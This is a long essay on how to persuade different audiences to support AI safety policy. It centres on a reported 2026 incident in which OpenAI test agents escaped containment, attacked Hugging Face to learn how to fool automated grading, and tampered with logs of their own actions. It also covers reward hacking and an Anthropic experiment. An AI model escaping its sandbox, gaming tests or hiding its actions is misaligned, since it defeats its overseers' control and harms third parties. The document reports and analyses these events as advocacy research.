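An advocate who tells this story has to get it right, because the listener may look it up. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers and spread through them over a weekend. The system reached a limited set of internal data and several of the company's passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

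On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some usual safeguards disabled, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software that OpenAI was using, got online and attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, six days after the last focus group. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Agents that were meant to work separately had left one another messages and divided up the work. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was.

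The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken in.

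Advocates can easily misstate why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that they were trying to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so they could fool it. Advocates can safely say that the agents broke in to cheat on a test, since that fits both accounts. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, which supports the word "deception" in Engagious' sequence.

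A sceptic will probably reply that OpenAI told its models to hack, removed the safeguards and got what it asked for. This objection has some merit, since OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. But the models were told to break into practice software, not another company. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. An advocate should mention the hacking test at the start, because a listener who finds out about it later may feel tricked.

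The incident is weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test and Hugging Face detected and stopped them. It is much better evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for days without noticing, which many listeners would otherwise have found hard to believe.

### Who should give the warning

Engagious doesn't explain why the executives failed to convince conservatives. Some may have taken the warnings as a sales pitch, as a quarter of Americans did when Politico asked about such warnings that September. Others may have wondered why anyone who believed the warning would keep building the technology. The second script also described an event instead of making predictions, so conservatives may have objected more to the predictions than to the people making them. Researchers could separate these explanations by having different speakers describe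 the same incident to different groups.

The Hugging Face story is harder to dismiss as marketing because Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack before anyone knew who was behind it, and OpenAI had to admit that its monitoring had failed. A determined cynic could still say that OpenAI was showing off its models' power, so it is better to cite Hugging Face first.

A speaker who has dealt with the problem and has nothing to sell seems a sensible choice for most audiences. Hospital managers, for example, might listen to a manager whose own hospital lost the use of its computers in a cyberattack. But this is common sense, and the focus groups didn't test it.

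### Moral language

Another way to reach conservatives is *moral reframing*, arguing for a policy by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's. It draws on research that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In that research, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives did, and less on the other three.

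*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) tested this on 308 Americans recruited through online classified ads. Some read about the harm people do to nature and the need to protect it. Others read about pollution and contamination and the need to purify the environment, alongside pictures such as one of a forest covered in rubbish. A control group read a history of neckties.

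Conservatives who read the purity message scored about 0.6 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the harm message. In the purity group, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly. Compared with conservatives who read the necktie article, those who read the purity message scored only about 0.4 points higher on environmental attitudes, and their 0.3-point gain in support for environmental laws was not quite significant.

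The "conservatives" in this result were also quite moderate. The sample leaned left, averaging 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of that average. That is about 4.4, just above the midpoint of 4, so the result provides little evidence about strong conservatives.

Later attempts have mostly failed. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, a preregistered study of 705 American adults, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) tested separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity. None of these messages narrowed the political gap more than an ordinary environmental message did. An earlier study, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported success with patriotic appeals, but Voit and colleagues failed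 to replicate it in two studies published in 2026.

Wrong assumptions about what conservatives value may be part of the problem. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people and asked them about their values instead of guessing. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. An advocate who assumes that a Republican audience wants to hear about purity could therefore do worse than one who talks about protecting people.

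Researchers have also tried moral reframing on AI, but to make conservatives more favourable to it. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) gave 400 Americans either a purity argument for using AI in health care, which promised fewer diseased and infected people, or a fairness argument, which promised fairer access to care. The purity argument didn't persuade conservatives significantly more than the fairness argument, and it persuaded liberals less. They then recruited 200 conservatives and added appeals to tradition and patriotism. Average support was 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one.

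Castelo and Ward suggest that such arguments might work better coming from a trusted conservative than from university researchers in an online survey, but they didn't test this. We also can't tell from their results whether moral language could make conservatives more cautious about AI. That may be easier, since the conservatives in their studies already trusted AI less for important tasks such as driving.

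Moral arguments can also make people less willing to compromise. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral arguments persuaded people, but the moral ones also led them to see the issue in more moral terms, which could make compromise harder. That is a drawback for a bill like SB 53, which passed only after large concessions. *Framing Morality*, a review of experiments on moral appeals, found that non-moral appeals sometimes worked as well as moral ones or better, and that moral appeals could backfire with people who knew little about the subject or opposed the position.

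An advocate probably loses little by leaving out language aimed at conservatives. Protecting children is already a good opening, and it appeals to care, which most people on the left and right value.

### Religious audiences

Religious leaders have given advocates language that audiences may already trust. In May 2025, evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI. The main organisers were Johnnie Moore, who had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at his 2017 inauguration. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, the leaders supported AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Fox News counted 18 signatories and reported that they asked for a council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

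These speakers are close to what Castelo and Ward had in mind. They mentioned loss of control directly, but they also praised useful AI and told Trump that America could lead the world in it. A conservative listener can agree with them without feeling disloyal to the president or hostile to technology. The letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, appears on a website of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. An advocate who quotes the letter should know this, because a suspicious listener may ask who was behind it.

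The National Association of Evangelicals made a less dramatic argument in *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence*. It asked Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, because AI was already affecting schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. That statement suits a church audience that dislikes talk of superintelligence, and it supports one of Engagious' six rules.

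Pope Leo XIV went further in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* quotes him as saying that AI must be "disarmed" and that it is not permissible to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. PBS describes this as another point of conflict with the Trump administration. Many of the Americans Toscano and Stone surveyed agreed with a statement of the pope's, but they didn't know it was his, so the result doesn't measure his influence as a speaker. His name might remind Trump supporters of his conflict with the administration, which has little to do with incident reporting.

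In the University of British Columbia research, people who believed divine forces would cause the apocalypse were less keen on preventive measures. But in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, evangelicals were somewhat more worried about AI than other Christians. Both findings can be true, because being evangelical is not the same as expecting God to end the world soon. Neither justifies assuming that a congregation will be fatalistic.

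An advocate speaking to a congregation can mostly avoid a debate about prophecy by arguing that companies should admit when their AI systems break into other people's computers, rather than that AI may end the world. Someone who believes that God alone decides when history ends may still take everyday precautions, such as locking the front door at night.

### A short case for incident reporting

The following speech is for a sceptical conservative audience and is 150 words long.

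> (1) Many of you already worry about what chatbots are telling your kids. (2) Something happened this July that sounds like a movie, but it's real. (3) OpenAI was testing AI agents on practice hacking problems when the agents got around the controls keeping them offline and broke into another company, Hugging Face. (4) Nobody told them to, and OpenAI didn't know for about a week. (5) The damage was limited, but next time it could be a bank or a hospital, and a more capable system could be much harder to stop. (6) I'm asking for one rule, not a new bureaucracy. (7) If a company's AI breaks out of a test or into somebody else's computers, the company would have to tell the state attorney general within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. (8) Companies that have their systems under control will have nothing to report, and we should find out about the others before their systems hurt somebody.

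| Sentence | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with a worry the audience probably has | Engagious heard widespread concern about children, who also came second in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking |
| 2 | Admits that the story sounds like fiction before a listener objects | Engagious did this in its second script, but did not test it separately |
| 3 | Describes a real event and mentions the hacking test openly | Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts |
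| 4 | Shows that the developer lost control | OpenAI says no human directed the actions, and Forlini reports the delay. OpenAI left its exact instructions to the agents out of its August report |
| 5 | Concedes the limits of the incident and introduces the larger danger | Hugging Face found limited access to internal data. The rest is a forecast, so the speaker says "could" |
| 6 | Answers the objection that conservatives are most likely to have | Conservatives in Engagious' groups mistrusted bureaucracy |
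| 7 | Makes a precise request that includes near misses | The 15 days come from California's SB 53, which leaves out most escapes that injure nobody |
| 8 | Gives people who trust the companies a reason to agree | Participants in Engagious' first round supported the rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. Nobody has tested this wording |

The speech leaves out extinction because the request doesn't depend on it. If someone asks whether AI could kill everyone, the speaker should say what they believe.

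A well-informed listener might point out that both companies went public without this rule. The speaker can reply that Hugging Face happened to catch the intruder, and that another victim might not have. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

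A harder objection is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had nothing to send the attorney general during the week when it didn't know about the break-in. An advocate should concede this and say it is a good reason to require better monitoring as well.

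## Persuading legislators

A legislator who likes an advocate's short speech about an incident-reporting rule still has to decide whether to support the rule in public. Colleagues, reporters and constituents will want reasons, and the advocate won't be there to supply them. A private briefing therefore has to give the legislator a problem they can explain to others, some protection against ridicule and a next step.

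### What a briefing has to supply

Most legislators start with little knowledge of AI and little time to learn more. Leticia García Martínez runs the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians in those meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems.

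*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Overall, 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their job, and 30 per cent felt well enough informed.

An argument can persuade legislators at the time and still be too detailed, because a parliamentarian who has forgotten it a week later will avoid speaking about it. García Martínez looks for lines that people can repeat, such as that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a model learns from data, and its developers can't tell how it works by inspecting it. That also helps explain how a model could deceive its users even though nobody programmed it to.

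Legislators also need *political cover*, which is evidence they can cite to show that a position is respectable or popular. ControlAI brings recent newspaper articles to its meetings, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them. It also cites a poll it ran with YouGov in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

Public concern may make it politically safer for legislators to act on some subjects than on others. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. The public's attention to AI tended to rise before Congress's did, but among particular subjects this was true only of the economic side of AI, not of ethics. This is weak evidence that the public influenced Congress, because both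 groups may have been reacting to the same news at different speeds. But it hints that letters from constituents about jobs could move a legislator more than letters about ethics.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single legislator cannot stop a company from building superintelligence but can put a question to a minister, propose an amendment or introduce the advocate to a colleague. García Martínez now mentions such steps earlier in the meeting.

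### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The best experiment on legislators and AI measured whether legislators would pay attention at all. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. This was a *field experiment*, a randomised comparison in real conditions that measures what people do. The offices didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to show researchers more interest than they felt.

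There were six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. For each kind of content, one email presented AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

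Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 34 per cent compared with the control emails, and expert information by 28 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The competition frame also did as well as the ethics frame among legislators of both parties.

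These percentages are increases relative to the control group, and the paper's abstract doesn't give the share of offices that engaged. As a hypothetical example, suppose each kind of content went to 2,430 offices and 5 per cent of the control group engaged, or about 122 offices. A 34 per cent increase for stories would bring that to 163 offices, or 6.7 per cent, and a 28 per cent increase for expert information would bring it to 156, or 6.4 per cent. The difference between the two would be seven offices, and more than nine in ten offices in every group would not have engaged.

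The control email was also a weak comparison, because it described the history of a think tank, which few people want to read about. So the experiment mainly shows that telling legislators about AI works better than telling them about your organisation.

No office received a message about extinction or loss of control, so the experiment doesn't show how legislators would have responded to one. It took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when few legislators had reason to hold a view on AI. The results count against the idea that legislators care about AI only as a source of growth or national power, because a story about a wrongful arrest interested them just as much.

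Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did offices in states that had done less about AI. An advocate with time for only a few states might begin with a well-staffed legislature that hasn't yet passed an AI law. But Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

### Why attention isn't support

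Research on subjects other than AI suggests that stories are better at getting legislators' attention than at winning their votes. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 messages. The recipients had already championed the issue, so they were an easier audience than most. Clicking on an email also doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and an assistant may have done the clicking.

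Stories did worse when researchers measured legislators' support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators in late 2019. The researchers expected stories to help, but found that stories could reduce support. In the team's earlier research, a story about giving every family a fair chance had increased support among the general public.

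Winett and colleagues note that the public tends to think of childcare as a family need, while legislators must weigh costs, trade-offs and political consequences. If that explains the difference, a moving story about a teenager and a chatbot could leave a legislator wondering what the advocate's bill would cost and who would oppose it. The advocate should answer those questions soon after telling the story.

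### A British campaign that put extinction first

ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to sign a public statement whose first sentence is about extinction, which was much riskier than sending them an email about facial recognition. García Martínez showed the statement to several staffers and MPs beforehand, and they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. About 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

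By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 per cent went on to sign. García Martínez had reported a rate of one in three a year earlier.

The staffers were plainly wrong that nobody would sign. But the wording made it easier than they may have realised. The statement has three parts:

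1. Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.
2. Specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
3. Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks if the government keeps its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

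The first part of the statement reports what other people said, so it is true even if they were wrong. A parliamentarian who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign because of the second part, or just to hold the government to a promise. The statement also praises specialised AI, which protects signatories from the charge of being against technology. It is therefore partly what Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement, although its supporters have to tolerate the word "extinction" above their names.

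García Martínez uses the same method in meetings. If an employee of a campaign group asserts that AI could cause extinction, the listener will ask how, and the employee has little authority to answer. So the briefing begins with the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, then explains why they are worried. When some parliamentarians respond that executives are hyping their products, García Martínez points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same.

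This seems to conflict with Engagious's American focus groups, where warnings from AI executives failed to convince conservatives. The audiences differed in country and party, and ControlAI's list includes scientists as well as executives. The format may also matter, because an advocate in a meeting can answer a suspicion about motives as soon as someone raises it, which a recorded message can't do.

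### How to read the 125 signatures

We don't know whether mentioning extinction attracted signatures, put people off or made no difference, because ControlAI didn't show any parliamentarians a version of the statement without its first sentence. A version about security alone might have drawn 80 signatures or 200.

The 48.5 per cent figure also leaves out people who signed without a meeting and those who ignored ControlAI's emails or declined to meet, who were presumably less interested on average. The campaign held more than 160 meetings. If each was with one undecided politician, about 80 signed afterwards and roughly 45 of the 125 signed some other way. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents alone, so colleagues may have persuaded many of the others.

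According to García Martínez, the first ten signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters risked standing alone. Support then grew steadily to between 40 and 50 signatures, after which supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. The later politicians may have been friendlier to begin with, which could explain some of the rise in the signing rate.

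Concern about a present harm also helped one extinction campaign get legislators to listen, much as Baum hoped in 2018. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was good enough and to look into AI more deeply.

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found. They used ControlAI's own figures, let ControlAI comment on a draft and concluded that the organisation deserves more funding. They declare this conflict of interest openly, which is to their credit, but they also chose the campaigns for comparison and judged how demanding each one's request was.

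Those judgements affect the result. The assessment's example of a demanding request is backing a specific piece of legislation, yet it puts ControlAI's request in the most demanding category even though the statement names no bill. Speed also depends on who is counted, since only about 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but it had rich and well-connected backers and a cause that many MPs already supported. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and about three people working on the campaign.

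The result is still impressive for such a small team. It shows that advocates can mention extinction to a legislator without ending the conversation, but it doesn't show that opening with extinction was the best approach.

### What the supporters did next

Signatures matter if they lead to action, and some of ControlAI's supporters have acted. In December 2025, MPs used debates and articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. The following month, the House of Lords discussed the subject in two debates, one about an international moratorium.

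In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. By early May the Commons had not yet considered it.

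Sobel has also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that it would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding human authorities. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide agreement. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law.

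In the parts of the speech that Pinsent Masons quotes, Sobel described superintelligence as a danger to Britain's security. Sobel compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told colleagues that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. An MP can use that language without asking colleagues to imagine human extinction. It is also close to the second part of ControlAI's statement, so ControlAI had given its supporters another argument they could repeat.

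Supporters can also add aims of their own. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Fortune that AI companies are racing towards something that could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain relies on American and Chinese models. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) quotes her as defining success partly as serious investment in British AI. Such investment needn't conflict with a ban on superintelligence, but it could create more companies with a reason to oppose one.

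The campaign has had much less contact with the people who decide government policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Hearing one side so much more often can influence even a minister who has no loyalty to the companies. For an advocate in Britain, winning over a backbencher is mostly a way to put pressure on ministers.

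### How AI became a party issue

García Martínez noticed little difference between British parties. A meeting depended more on whether the lawmaker had experience in computing, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology. American advocates can't count on party mattering so little. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state politics between 2019 and 2022, when AI was still unusually nonpartisan, to find out what made it partisan.

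In a survey of 129 state legislators at the end of 2021 and the start of 2022, 73 per cent said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted replied, so the exact numbers deserve caution. The parties disagreed more about what to do. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Support for increasing the government's own expertise in AI was 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

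Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern among local officials. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected the same effects from AI but differed over policy. The share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI still rose from 43 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, and among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 per cent. An advocate meeting a sceptical Republican may therefore do better to spend less time on the danger and more on why the proposed rule is modest.

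Some remedies are unpopular with officials regardless of the harm they are meant to address. In the same survey, 76 per cent favoured retraining workers, but 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income. Anyone who opens a briefing with job losses should say early which of these they want.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed several bills to see what divided the parties. They looked at how supporters defined the problem, which remedy they proposed, who spoke for the bill and which existing policy area it fell into. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican named Chaney sponsored a bill on software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. Chaney then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill had only narrowly got through committee, but it passed unanimously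 after legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias.

The new argument changed the law as well as legislators' attitudes. Idaho's law gave the public access to how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets, but left out the rule against bias. This was a good result for people who mainly wanted openness but a poor one for those who mainly wanted fairness. Similarly, in Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 requirement that employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 requirement that certain employers report applicants' race.

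Who speaks for a bill may matter too. In 2021, Colorado passed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing by a party-line vote. Civil rights and consumer groups spoke for it, insurers spoke against it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. The bills differed in too many other ways for the academics' support to fully explain the Republican votes. For example, the companies selling facial recognition had few allies among the people who used it.

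In Idaho, the bail insurance industry campaigned for the bill because software that led courts to release more people threatened its business. Advocates of AI safety could find similarly unexpected allies. A bank or hospital that buys AI may want its supplier to report break-ins, even if its managers have never thought about extinction.

Loss of control, such as an AI agent escaping a test, has the advantage of seeming new to legislators. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators cooperated more easily on problems that seemed new than on ones that revived an old party dispute. But none of the bills they studied dealt with loss of control, and all of them had passed. They also warn that the parties have since hardened their positions and that AI companies now lobby in a more organised way.

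### Planning a 20-minute briefing

ControlAI's briefings last 45 minutes, but a 20-minute meeting has time for only one problem and one request. How the meeting begins should depend on the request. The table compares two requests that need different briefings.

| Choice | Incident reporting | A ban on developing superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The break-in at Hugging Face | The 2023 extinction statement and the scientists who signed it |
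| When to discuss extinction | If the legislator asks | Near the start, because the request depends on it |
| Political cover | Polls on independent safety standards, and a local employer who supports the rule | Polls on slowing AI development, and the names of legislators who already support a ban |
| Next step | Co-sponsor a bill | Question a minister or agency head in public |
| Part to protect | Reports of break-ins that injure nobody | Coverage of models that companies haven't released |
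| Part to give up | The exact deadline for reports | The size of the fines |

The last two rows follow García Martínez's advice to know which parts of a proposal are essential and which can be conceded. An advocate who hasn't decided this beforehand may give up the provision on near misses to save a 15-day deadline.

Suppose an advocate is meeting a Republican state senator to ask for an incident-reporting rule. The advocate could spend three minutes asking what the senator has heard about AI and what worries people in the district, then five describing the break-in, including that OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. The next four minutes could cover what the rule requires, what it would cost companies and why it needs no new agency. The advocate could then spend three minutes on the bill and what a co-sponsor would have to do, and leave five for questions. Nobody has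 tested these timings, and they won't hold if the senator talks a lot.

The advocate should use some of the question time to find out why a legislator objects. One British parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. More evidence about the risks wouldn't have answered that objection. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. The Hugging Face case supports a more specific reply, that a board can't stop something the company hasn't noticed.

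If the senator agrees to help, the advocate should leave one page with the bill number, two sentences the senator could say to a reporter, and a phone number for questions. If the senator won't commit, the advocate should still ask which colleague might be interested, because ControlAI found some of its later supporters that way.

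## Persuading engineers and AI researchers

Unlike a state senator, an engineer can check most of an advocate's technical claims about AI, and may have to do the extra work if the argument succeeds. It usually helps to describe safety as part of building a system properly, in terms engineers already use for other software. A system should be *reliable*, so that it keeps working in conditions its developers didn't try. It should be *secure*, so that neither an attacker nor the system itself can get past its limits. Its *specification*, the statement of what it should do, should match what its developers want. An engineer can care about all three without having any view about extinction.

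### The cleaning robot

The best-known example of this approach is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in 2016, when most public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. They mentioned these scenarios but set them aside, saying that researchers could discuss accidents without them and that invoking them often made the discussion speculative and imprecise. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that researchers could start working on at once.

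| Problem | What the robot might do | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | The designers left something out of the goal |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The goal rewards a measurement instead of the result |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | People can't afford to check every decision |
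| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Some mistakes are too dangerous to learn from |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor by methods it learned in an office | Training didn't cover the new setting |

Reward hacking is the clearest example of a long-term worry that has become a present fault. Developers often train AI by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep an office clean but can only score what the robot's camera sees. The robot loses a point every minute for each mess in view, there are ten messes, and each takes a minute to clean. If it cleans them all, it loses 10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 55 points. If it switches off the camera, it loses none, so a robot that discovers this will learn to do it.

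The designer could add a penalty for a dark camera, but then the robot might cover the mess with something it can't see through. Amodei and colleagues argue that such failures have common causes, so they are a research problem as well as a series of careless mistakes. For example, more complicated systems have more loopholes, and designers often can't measure the result they want. If a person decides the score, the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The cleaning robot example thus leads to one of the main arguments about loss of control without assuming that anyone will build a superintelligence.

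The paper says openly that its research should help with long-term risks as well as short-term ones, so a sceptic who reads to the end has no reason to feel tricked.

In 2016 the evidence for reward hacking included programs that exploited glitches in video games. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on where such behaviour comes from. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. None of the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. An engineer who doubts that a scoring bug could lead to anything serious will probably find this evidence more persuasive than a thought experiment.

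The comparison with ordinary engineering can also reassure people too much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that some software safety methods apply to AI but warns that developers can't rely on them alone. Developers train a large model instead of writing its behavior in code, so there is no faulty line for a programmer to correct. An advocate should mention this difference, or the engineer may assume that the existing quality team can handle the risks.

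### Whether talk of extinction keeps researchers away

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that people now identify AI safety too closely with existential risk. They think this may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures.

They reviewed published research on AI safety to show how broad the field is. They searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which they finished on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening and reading these, they kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

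The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred pictures that a program misclassifies or wrongly labelled ones that it learns from. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included a few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work that engineers already do on aircraft and power stations.

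The review is good evidence that a researcher can do useful safety work without thinking about extinction. It is weaker evidence of how much of the field does such work, because the search term "robust" brings in many papers on accuracy whose authors might not call themselves safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also leaves out most unpublished papers and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. They counted papers without asking any researchers whether talk of extinction had put them off, so their claim about exclusion is a plausible guess.

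Leaving extinction out also has a drawback. If everyone describes the danger in terms of present faults, a problem that has no present version may get no attention. An example might be how to test a system that understands the test better than its testers do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) was written because its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They addressed AI researchers who were already interested in the subject and didn't try to persuade anyone else.

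A sensible compromise is to make the engineering case when recruiting people to work on today's systems, and to be explicit about the larger danger when the research is about it.

### What AI experts believe

Surveys give some idea of how many researchers would dispute the larger danger. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

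| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

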